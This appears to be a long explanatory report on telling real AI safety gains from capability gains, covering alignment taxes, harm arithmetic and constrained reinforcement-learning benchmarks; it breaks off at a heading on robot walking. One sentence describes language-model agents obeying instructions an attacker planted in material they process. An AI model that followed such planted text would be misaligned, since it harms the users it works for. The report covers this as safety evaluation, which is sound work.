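# When Capability Gains Are Presented as Safety Gains, and How to Tell

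## What the claim says and how to put it in testable form

Safetywashing is presenting work as progress in AI safety when it mainly makes AI systems more capable. Capability here means how well a system can do tasks, whatever their purpose. A safety gain is a reduction in the expected harm of a stated kind, relative to a stated baseline. Researchers and companies often treat capability gains as safety gains, many of them in good faith. Sometimes they are right, because a more efficient system can do less harm.

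Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the web forum LessWrong. Scholl modelled it on greenwashing, the environmentalists' term for companies making themselves or their products look greener than they are. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. Scholl thought greenwashing could also involve sincere people and small real benefits, so the new term allowed for both from the start. For example, hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up care about it.

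Scholl's AI example was a company that had recently launched to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. An API is the interface through which one program operates another. The company called this work the "safest path to general intelligence." As Scholl understood the argument, the work would collect feedback about people's preferences, and people often want AI systems to act in the world more easily, which a system that could use every API could do. Scholl guessed that the project would harm safety, but admitted in a footnote to knowing nothing about it beyond the company's website. The post doesn't name the company, but the description fits Adept, a start-up that raised $65 million in 2022. The newsletter Import AI (2022) quoted Adept's launch text, which promised a software collaborator "becoming more helpful and aligned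 with every human interaction." Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The quoted text claims that helpfulness and alignment both increase with use, but it includes no way to check whether either one reduces harm.

Others may have used the word earlier, since a commenter under *Safetywashing* recalled hearing it a lot while working in AI ethics in 2018. Scholl searched LessWrong and Google before writing and found little. The term has since appeared in academic papers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), for example, applies it to cases where ordinary scaling (more parameters or more computing power) passes for safety progress.

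The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a January 2023 post, pointed out that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. Judging a safety claim therefore has to begin with restating it so that a measurement could contradict it.

### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

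Making a system better at its task usually makes it less prone to accidents. For example, a driving system that recognizes pedestrians more reliably hits fewer of them. But greater competence also raises the damage a system can do if somebody misuses it or its designers give it the wrong goal. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe another link between safety and capability in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks that shares its title with Scholl's post. They argue that people prefer intelligent assistants, so a system that fits human preferences better may also be far more capable. They note that speed and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computing.

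Capability gains can improve safety, and safety work can improve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observe that a better internal model of the world makes an agent more capable and can also make it less likely to cause unintended side effects. Work to make a model truthful will partly make it more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. When safety research speeds up general AI capability as a side effect, the speed-up is called a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety result to work on honesty and on calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right).

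Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction more sharply in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of classifier performance). They concede that fewer misclassifications and false statements look like safety improvements, but argue that "reliability is not safety." A more accurate classifier can make automated surveillance more effective, which leaves the people being watched worse off.

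Safety also does not reliably improve as capability grows. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to particular people's lives, and a higher harm score on it means a safer model. Moving from Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to Claude-Opus-4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the harm score by 0.09. Moving from Gemini-3-Flash to Gemini-3.1-Pro raised capability by 0.61 and the harm score by only 0.11. One benchmark cannot establish how models behave in general, but it is enough to show that we cannot infer a safety gain from a capability gain alone.

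### How systems learn, and three arguments from efficiency

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many steps, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, so that the agent collects more reward. Training in the physical world can itself do damage. For example, a robot that learns to walk this way falls often before it walks well.

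In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write sample answers for the model to imitate, then compare answers that the model produces. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Human judgement is the expensive part of this process. Most of the harm at issue comes later, when people use the finished model.

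There are three arguments that efficiency improves safety. A system may learn faster, and so spend less time in the early phase when it makes most of its mistakes. It may generalize better, performing well in situations absent from its training, so that fewer of them end badly. Or it may need fewer interactions, whether with the world (robot trials, test miles) or with human supervisors (labels, corrections, emergency stops).

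Sample efficiency measures how few interactions or examples a system needs to reach a given level of performance. It is different from training speed, though the two often improve together. A developer who runs a thousand simulated robots in parallel finishes training sooner, but may not reduce the total number of trials.

All three arguments are missing a step. Faster learning prevents harm only if the training steps it saves were dangerous, and better generalization does so only if the system's aims carry over to new situations along with its skill. Cutting human supervision saves money, but it may also remove the person who would have noticed a fault.

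### Counting expected harm

A piece of bookkeeping from road safety shows where the missing steps lie:

expected harm = exposure × harm rate × severity

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a system could cause harm, such as training steps, miles driven or queries answered. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per occasion, and severity is the average harm per event. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of injured people as exposure, times accidents per unit of exposure, times injured people per accident. The units cancel, so the equation holds regardless of what causes the accidents. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* guidance, updated in May 2025, uses the same three factors for automated vehicles.

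Exposure is the factor that people most easily overlook. The engineering standard in Electropedia's *risk* (2013) entry defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but that probability can refer to one use, one year or a whole fleet. Nilsson complained that analysts often calculate a risk without presenting the exposure figures, and that researchers seldom study how safety measures change the amount of traffic.

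Suppose a chatbot answers 1 million health questions a month. Two answers in every 10,000 are harmful, and each harmful answer costs the person who follows it $500 on average. Expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.0002 × $500, or $100,000 a month. A new version halves the error rate to 1 in 10,000, and its quality attracts enough people to triple use. Expected harm is now 3,000,000 × 0.0001 × $500, or $150,000 a month. Total harm has risen by half even though each answer is half as likely to be harmful. If severity stays the same, halving the error rate reduces total harm only when use less than doubles.

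If a system can cause several kinds of harm, each kind needs its own product of likelihood and severity. Keeping the products separate makes it possible to see that greater capability can reduce the rate of accidents while making misuse more severe. Adding the products requires a common unit, and choosing one means deciding, for instance, how many minor injuries equal a death.

The arithmetic is much weaker for harms without any record, such as a catastrophe that has never happened, because the harm rate is then somebody's judgement instead of a count. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a looser formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, and say that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Kroll and colleagues criticize estimates that multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, because accidents can happen when every component works to specification.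 The road-safety equation avoids that criticism only when its harm rate comes from counting harm in the whole system as people use it.

### Rewriting the claim

The claim "Our method makes robot learning safer" is compatible with almost any result. To make it testable, a reader has to specify the harm, whether it occurs in training or use, the baseline, and who is harmed. The table does this for one invented claim of each type.

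| Vague claim | Harm, and who bears it | Stage | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It learns faster, so it is safer" | Injuries to staff in the test area | Training | The older algorithm on the same robot, trained to the same walking speed |
| "It generalizes better, so it is safer" | Pedestrians struck on roads absent from the training data | Use | The current version over the same roads and distance |
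| "It needs less human input, so it is safer" | Users who act on dangerous advice | Use | The same base model, trained with the full amount of human feedback |

The stage matters because a safety gain in training can disappear once the system is in use. A robot that learns with one-fifth as many falls also costs less to train, so its maker may sell it to many more workplaces.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the chatbot example, total harm rose by half compared with the previous month's chatbot. But suppose the 2 million extra questions used to go to a website that gave harmful advice 4 times in 10,000. Then the launch replaced 1,000 harmful answers, 200 from the chatbot and 800 from the website, with 300, which cut harm by 70 percent. Anyone who makes or disputes the claim therefore has to say where the new use came from.

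Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. If nothing replaced the extra questions, the chatbot's original users now receive 100 harmful answers a month, down from 200, while newcomers receive another 200. A company that surveys only its long-standing customers will find a real improvement.

### Four verdicts

A claim in this form can end in one of four verdicts.

*No safety effect.* The stated harm does not change. The system learns faster or scores higher, but the steps it saved were harmless, or the score is unrelated to the harm.

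*The stated harm falls only because the system is more capable.* It would have fallen just as far in any equally capable system built without the supposed safety method.

*Differential safety progress* means that safety improves by more than general capability growth alone would bring. Suppose a model built with a new method fails dangerously 8 times in 10,000 tasks. Its predecessor failed 20 times, and equally capable models built without the method fail 12 times. The new model has 12 fewer failures than its predecessor. Capability accounts for 8 of those 12 (20 − 12) and the method for 4 (12 − 8).

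The verdict is *higher total risk* when expected harm rises once we include growth in use and the harms the claim left out. This verdict overrides the others because a method can reduce the harm it targets and still increase total harm.

The cleanest way to separate a method's effect from that of general capability is a fixed-model comparison, which tests the same base model with and without the method. Some language-model agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the material they process. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced such weaknesses substantially more than general scaling would predict, which points to differential progress.

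Where no matched pair of models exists, researchers compare many models and ask whether the more capable ones also score as safer. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the models' order on one score agrees with their order on the other, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues applied this measure to dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

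Costs are a further clue. An alignment tax is the performance or expense that developers give up to make a system safer. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general test minus the score of the same model after safety training. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, separates three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, development effort, and delay before release. Leike also converts lost performance into computing power. If the safer model has to make four attempts on a tenth of its tasks to match the original, and one attempt on the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the computation, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike wrote 40 percent.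 A reader's correction appears with *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*.)

The tax is negative when the safer method also performs better. Leike's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. On prompts from OpenAI's own test site, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training often reduces a model's reasoning ability. Its method reduces this loss by training the model on its own answers, with guidance from a frozen copy of itself that has safety instructions in its prompt. Different baselines explain much of the contrast between the two results. GPT-3 was a raw pretrained model that was awkward to use, so almost any post-training made it more helpful. Fu and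 colleagues started from reasoning models that had already been through post-training and had more ability to lose.

### Whether harm reduced by way of capability counts

People who accept "less harm, but only by way of capability" as safety progress can argue that a pedestrian saved by a better vision system is saved even if the improvement was general. They can add that companies adopt what is profitable. Leike argues that an alignment tax hinders the adoption of alignment techniques in a competitive market, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the hopeful version of the same point. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and says that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. It also says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise, and checking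 that requires measuring the two separately.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would not give safety credit for improvements that come from general capability. They argue that general capability has a mixed effect on safety, so such an improvement may lower one risk while raising another. General capability is also far from neglected, and they think safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default. Some might object that certain safety problems can only be studied in stronger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems do not require stronger systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. They do not regard capability as bad in itself, and they warn against setting safety and capabilities researchers against each other.

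Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. A transport regulator deciding whether a new driving system may replace an old one needs to know whether fewer people will die, and can reasonably ignore where the improvement came from. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety needs to know what its money would add. If ordinary commercial development would have reduced deaths by the same amount a year later, the grant's effect is one year of fewer deaths, plus whatever else the extra capability makes possible.

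## Faster learning in simulation: counting unsafe steps

Simulation is the easiest place to check whether an agent that learns from fewer trials also makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The simulator can log every unsafe step, and researchers can repeat a whole training run with one thing changed.

The argument that faster learning makes training safer is common in model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions and then practices partly on its own predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone, which cannot freely crash into obstacles while it learns. Whether the method is practical can therefore depend on how many real flights the model saves.

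Fewer training steps mean less exposure to hazards, but the rate of harm per step may rise because some agents learn faster by taking bolder actions. An agent may also get good at the task quickly while ignoring the hazards, because its reward doesn't account for them.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer who wants the agent to keep away from people has to subtract a penalty from the reward and guess its size. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, point out that the designer cannot check this guess before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a well-chosen penalty shapes only the finished policy and puts no limit on harm during training.

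They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach. It gives the agent a cost signal that is separate from its reward, and the problem becomes:

maximize expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task). Cost is the sum of safety costs over the same episode, and a person chooses its limit, d. In the experiments, an unsafe step costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and d is 25. An agent can therefore take 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint. Anyone who sees an agent called "safe" in this literature should look for the value of d.

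Lagrangian methods, a common family of solutions, adjust the penalty during training. The agent maximizes return − λ × (cost − d), where d is the cost limit. Training raises λ while cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while cost is under the limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compared this approach with simply subtracting costs from reward. On the easiest versions of its eight tasks, both approaches kept the agent within the limit in 88 percent of cases. On the hardest versions, the Lagrangian method did so in 100 percent of cases and plain subtraction in 25 percent.

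A critic can object that constraints only move the alignment problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it wrongly. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also expect a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets would. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it in their experiments.

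### Safety Gym and the 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, with the paper. In each environment, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered area whose layout changes every episode. It has to keep off marked patches of floor and avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. Three robots (a simple Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo), three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments.

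Ray and colleagues judge an algorithm by the return of its final policy, by whether that policy keeps its cost within the limit, and by its cost rate. Cost rate is the sum of all safety costs in training divided by the number of training steps. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They prefer cost rate to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also prefer it to measures that count only the excess over the limit, since an unsafe step under the limit still carries risk.

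The table shows their results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 environments. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore the costs, and the other three are designed to keep costs within the limit. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Violation is the cost per episode above the limit. All figures are relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
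|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO achieved 9 percent more return than PPO, the other unconstrained learner, but it was not safer. Its cost rate was practically the same, and its final policy went further over the limit.

However, the averages hide a reversal between tasks. TRPO earned 44 percent more return than PPO on the Point tasks and 16 percent more on the Car tasks, and its violation was slightly lower on both (by 3 and 9 percent). On the Doggo tasks, TRPO earned 31 percent less return and its violation was 51 percent higher. The figures therefore show that a large gain in skill changed safety very little, not that a better learner is more dangerous. On the Point tasks, 44 percent more return came with a cost rate only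 3 percent lower, and with three training runs per environment, a difference that small could be chance.

Adding a constraint changed safety far more. The Lagrangian methods cut the cost rate by about three-quarters and nearly eliminated violations, but they also reduced the return by between two-thirds and three-quarters. Some of the safety improvement was probably due to robots reaching fewer hazards because they had not learned to walk. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return as a fraction of PPO's rounded to 0.00. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that the figures do not show the best any of the algorithms could do.

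These runs all had a fixed length, so they don't test one part of the efficiency argument, that a faster learner could stop training earlier and skip the remaining steps. In these runs, faster learning can only show up as a better final policy or a lower cost rate.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

CRAX, the benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 combinations. No method led both in how often it stayed within the safety limit and in how often it had the best return among the safe agents. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96 percent of combinations but had the best safe return in only 2. P3O, which keeps raising its penalty while the agent exceeds the limit, had the best safe return in 8 but stayed within the limit in only 71 percent. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update may change the policy, had the best safe return in 6 and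 stayed within the limit in 83 percent.

On some easy tasks, algorithms can now act safely with little loss in performance. In one recorded episode of the simplest navigation task, an algorithm called CRPO avoided most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while unconstrained PPO drove through them and reached 33. Across all 24 combinations, however, CRPO stayed within the limit only 58 percent of the time.

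Part of the reward that safe methods seem to give up is lost to poor tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one general learning setting, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Its cost stayed close to the limit under most of the settings they tried. This pure capability improvement made a safe method more attractive without making it any safer.

It is hard to tell from published scores whether the trade-off has narrowed since 2019, because the tasks have changed. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made most of their inherited tasks harder than the originals. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses Safety Gym tasks with modifications that speed up training, so its results can be compared fairly with each other but not directly with the 2019 figures. The CRAX results suggest that the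 trade-off can be small on simple navigation but persists on harder tasks.

CRAX leaves out model-based methods, which Ray and colleagues had thought especially promising. They argued that an agent without a memory of past experience or a model of its surroundings must keep having unsafe experiences in order to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-control policies inside a learned video predictor, so that risky exploration happens there instead of in the physical environment. But the predictor must itself learn what is dangerous. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a conflict between building an accurate model, which requires meeting potentially unsafe states, and avoiding those states perfectly, which requires knowing the hazards in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise holds that a learned model can help an agent see danger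 earlier but does not replace a safety layer.

The most direct recent evidence on speed is in an appendix to CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues compared how early four constrained algorithms reached good performance and how far they exceeded the limit during training. P3O learned fastest on average, scoring 0.59 on a scale where about 1 means reaching the best final return almost at once. It also exceeded the limit more than the others on all but one task. PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID, a variant with a better-damped penalty, learned at similar speeds (0.51 and 0.48), but PPOPID had fewer violations on every task where either had any. The four algorithms differ in several ways, so the comparison can't establish a cause, but P3O seems to have gained some of its speed by tolerating violations, and PPOPID's advantage seems to have come from its penalty rule.

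Graphics processors make training in CRAX up to 200 times faster than in comparable benchmarks, but they don't improve sample efficiency. Each agent trains for 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for the Point and Car robots in the 2019 experiments.

### Rate, total and use

Ray and colleagues justify cost rate partly by saying that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. That holds when two runs have the same length, but it may not hold if agent A trains for 10 million steps and agent B, which learns faster, trains for only 2 million.

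| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10 million | 2 million |
| Cost rate in training | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Unsafe steps in training | 500,000 | 160,000 |
| Unsafe share of steps in use | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Unsafe steps in total, after 17 million steps of use | 670,000 | 670,000 |

B looks worse than A by cost rate but much better by training total, with 340,000 fewer unsafe steps. But in use B takes 0.02 more unsafe steps per step than A, so its total stays lower for 340,000 / 0.02 = 17 million steps. At ten steps a second, a single robot running nonstop would reach that point in about 20 days, and a fleet of 100 would reach it in under five hours.

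If both agents train in simulation, their training mistakes hurt nobody, and A is safer from its first step in use. If they train among people and then do a short job, B may be safer. Which agent is safer depends on where they train and how long they work afterwards, and the cost rate doesn't include either fact.

A longer run can also lower the cost rate while adding unsafe steps. If A trained for another 10 million steps with 1 unsafe step in 100, its cost rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.03, but its unsafe steps would rise from 500,000 to 600,000. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run could "average away" unsafe behavior early in training, and their rule for ranking two agents requires equal training lengths.

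A reader therefore needs the number of unsafe steps the agent takes before it reaches a stated level of performance, and the unsafe rate of the finished policy. That rate has to be multiplied by the expected amount of use. The training total can sometimes be worked out from a paper's plots. For example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots cost per episode against the number of interactions, and adding up the cost over all the episodes gives the training total.

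Needing fewer samples does not guarantee fewer unsafe steps. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, report that their algorithm needs 25 to 29 percent fewer samples than competing algorithms. It collects more data when improving the reward conflicts with reducing the cost, and less data otherwise. With 25 percent fewer steps, the total number of unsafe steps falls unless the rate per step rises by a third or more (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). That is a fair margin, but only a count of unsafe steps can show whether the method stays within it. The algorithm also collects less data when the policy is well over the cost limit and only the cost matters, so some of the savings could come from the most dangerous part of training and some from the safest.

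### Scattered mistakes and long ones

Both the rate and the total count every unsafe step equally. A robot that brushes the edge of a forbidden zone 20 times gets the same score as one that drives in and stays for 20 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the long stay is usually worse and also teaches the robot less, because the robot learns where the edge is from experience near it.

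To calculate their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divide it by the episode's length. They take the largest value in each batch of training episodes, then average the highest of these values separately for the first, middle and last third of training.

They tried it on a small task in which an agent gets more reward the closer it moves to the center of a circular forbidden zone. In the hardest version, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, these values correspond to runs of roughly 10 unsafe steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC. The comparison puts CPO at a disadvantage, because its batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's held one, so a large maximum had more chances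 to appear in CPO's.

Yet WCSAC produced the better agent. Its final policy had a higher return than CPO's and an average cost of 0.01 per episode. CPO's average cost was 8.28, well over the limit of 5. A buyer who trains in simulation would prefer WCSAC, and one who has to train around fragile equipment might prefer CPO.

A low EMCC can also mislead on its own. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value on this task in the last two-thirds of training, 0.19, because it had settled into driving straight through the forbidden zone. It spent about 9 steps there in every episode and had stopped exploring for a better route.

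Cost per episode can also mislead when episodes can end early. In a hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian's early episodes had lower costs than those of the algorithm SAC-LB but were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues took episode length into account and judged SAC-LB's early exploration safer.

Eckel and colleagues' results also bear on the hope that a memory of past experience will reduce harm. WCSAC, SAC-LB and a related method learn from stored experience, whereas CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian use only fresh data. The longest stretches of unsafe steps generally got shorter over training for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. For the other three methods, the researchers found no clear trend, apart from occasional increases near the end. The averages come from three training runs each, so the pattern is suggestive at best, but reusing data did not guarantee safer learning.

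### Faster learning or an added safeguard

Several papers report fewer violations and faster learning together. A reader then has to work out which part of the method prevented the violations.

In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides, as in the board game Operation. Their method first learns reusable skills from a million recorded steps labeled for safe and unsafe behavior, then learns each new task in 50,000 steps. They compared it with SAC, a standard algorithm that starts from scratch, and with PARROT. The comparison with PARROT matters most because PARROT also learns skills from recordings but has no model of safety.

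| Task | SAC: success / violations | PARROT: success / violations | SAFER: success / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 2,045 | 0% / 6,332 | 21.0% / 610 |
| 2 | 0% / 876 | 12.8% / 307 | 87.4% / 51 |
| 3 | 0% / 1,055 | 25.7% / 13 | 89.3% / 10 |
| 4 | 0% / 2,736 | 16.1% / 541 | 28.1% / 455 |
| 5 | 0% / 2,188 | 33.9% / 2,414 | 54.4% / 1,707 |
| 6 | 2.3% / 756 | 6.3% / 932 | 83.3% / 7 |

On tasks 2, 3 and 4, PARROT learned more than SAC and had far fewer violations, so skills from good examples were enough to prevent many of them. On task 5, it learned much more than SAC but had no fewer violations. On task 1, it learned nothing and had three times as many violations as SAC. Across the six tasks, PARROT had about 10,500 violations, slightly more than SAC's 9,700, and SAFER had about 2,800.

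Slack and colleagues also removed the part of SAFER that represents safety. The success rate on tasks 2 and 5 then never passed 10 percent, and violations were high. The safety part clearly matters, but it affects both skill and safety, so we can't tell from this test how many violations it would prevent in an equally skilled agent. The 50,000-step count also leaves out the million recorded steps, some of which had to be unsafe for the method to work. If those recordings come from old accident logs, they add no new harm, but a company that had to produce them with a physical robot would need to count every violation in them.

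*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) describes a safeguard that also made agents learn faster. Agents played five simple games under rules such as "do not move up if a car is directly above." If an agent picked an action that broke a rule, the program replaced it with a random permitted one. The network and settings were the same with and without the rules. Agents with rules died less often in all five games and needed fewer episodes to match the best score of the agent without them.

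In a road-crossing game, the agents with rules passed the ordinary agent's performance in their first episode, before they could have learned much, so that early protection must have come from the rules. Nikonova and colleagues suggest that the rules also sped up learning by leaving fewer actions to explore. An agent penalized for collisions but given no rules did no better than the ordinary agent, so information about danger was not enough in that game.

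The paper acknowledges that its games were chosen because they reward safe play. In one, the whole task is to cross a road without being hit. These games leave out the conflict between speed and safety that a delivery robot faces when it can save time by cutting close to pedestrians. The best scores also come from training, when the stricter version of the method was still overriding the agent's choices. Anyone who wants to remove the rules before use would also need to test the agent with the rules switched off.

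*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani et al., 2019) reports the kind of comparison that separates the two explanations. A person watched the agent for up to the first 1,000 steps and blocked catastrophic moves, then a "blocker" program trained to imitate that person took over. The study tested a standard learner and a more efficient model-based one, each with and without the blocker, and counted catastrophes over 1,200 training episodes.

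| Method | Catastrophes, GridWorld | Catastrophes, Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 162 | 188 |
| Standard learner with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based learner | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based learner with blocker | 7 | 22 |

Efficient learning alone prevented 70 percent of the catastrophes in one environment and 47 percent in the other. The blocker alone prevented 67 and 16 percent. If each had cut the count by the same proportion when the two were combined, about 16 and 84 catastrophes would have remained, but only 7 and 22 did. This is probably because the model-based learner's behavior gave the blocker better training examples. After 1,000 supervised steps, the decisions of a blocker trained on that behavior matched the person's 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a blocker trained on the standard learner's behavior.

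This supports the efficiency argument, although the environments are tiny (GridWorld has 16 squares). The standard learner also never reached the maximum reward in either environment, so the count of unsafe steps combines the effects of learning sooner and ending up more competent.

*Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (Chen and Liu, 2023) lets us quantify exposure and harm rate separately. A simulated vehicle had to get past 50 moving obstacles, and 31.7 percent of its attempts ended in a collision. Adding a safety filter that corrects dangerous commands before the vehicle carries them out reduced this to 0.8 percent. Chen and Liu then added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. With the filter on, the bonus cut the interactions needed to master the task 38-fold, with a collision rate of 1.4 percent. The same bonus without the filter raised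 the collision rate to 47.8 percent.

The bonus therefore made the agent more dangerous when the filter was off, but sped up its learning when the filter was on. With the filter on, the agent needed 254 episodes to master the task without the bonus and 23 with it. If the collision rates held steady throughout, it would have had about 2 collisions along the way without the bonus (254 × 0.008) and 0.3 with it (23 × 0.014). Faster learning reduced the expected number of accidents because the drop in episodes outweighed the rise in collisions per episode, but only once the filter had removed most of the danger from each attempt.

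### What an ablation has to show

An ablation removes one part of a method and repeats the experiment. When a two-part method is claimed to improve both speed and safety, the ablation needs four versions: neither part, each part alone, and both together, as in the work of Prakash and colleagues. All four should use the same underlying learner and settings. A paper that reports only the versions with neither part and with both doesn't show how much each part contributed.

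The four versions also need a common stopping point. Researchers can train each one until it reaches the same return, then compare the unsafe steps taken up to that point, which captures the benefit of stopping early. A version that never reaches that return should count as a failure to learn, however few unsafe steps it took. In Chen and Liu's experiment, for example, the vehicle without a filter gradually learned to wait at the bottom of the map, where the obstacles could not reach it.

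After training, each agent needs to be tested in the form people will use. The test should include the safeguard if it will stay on, and should measure the rate of unsafe steps without it if the maker intends to remove it.

Chance plays a large part in training, so each algorithm needs enough repeated runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times and calculated how uncertain the scores would have been with fewer runs. The margin of error averaged about 40 percent of the score with three runs and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, which made the margin narrower than with all 20. Averaging over many environments, as in the Safety Gym table, reduces the effect of chance, but a claim about a single task from three runs deserves little weight.

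### What simulation leaves out

In Safety Gym, bumping a vase and hitting a moving object each incur a cost of 1. The marked danger areas are circles on the floor with no physical effect. These costs measure how often an agent breaks the rules but not how badly anyone would be hurt. A method could halve the count without reducing injuries if it prevents only light contacts.

Simulated agents also tend to have more information about their surroundings than physical machines do. Chen and Liu's filter relies on an exact model of the vehicle's motion and the correct positions and speeds of obstacles. Even with this information, some collisions remained because obstacles closed in from several sides and left no safe command. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings with camera images, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three,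 the agents earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the limit.

A simulator contains only the hazards its programmers put there, so an agent can score perfectly in it and still meet a danger that nobody thought to include, such as a child who runs after a ball. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world because human behavior is hard to simulate. Tomilin and colleagues describe a different trend, in which faster simulators train policies at large scale and some of those policies transfer to physical robots. To the extent that training stays in simulation, the safety case for a faster learner must rest on how the finished agent behaves.

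## Robots and vehicles: fewer trials, falls and human interventions

A robot that learns on physical hardware can break a leg, strip a gear or hit someone on any attempt. Learning from fewer attempts reduces that risk, so the argument that efficient learning is safer is stronger here than in simulation. But many robot-learning studies report training time but not damage.

### Learning to walk on hardware

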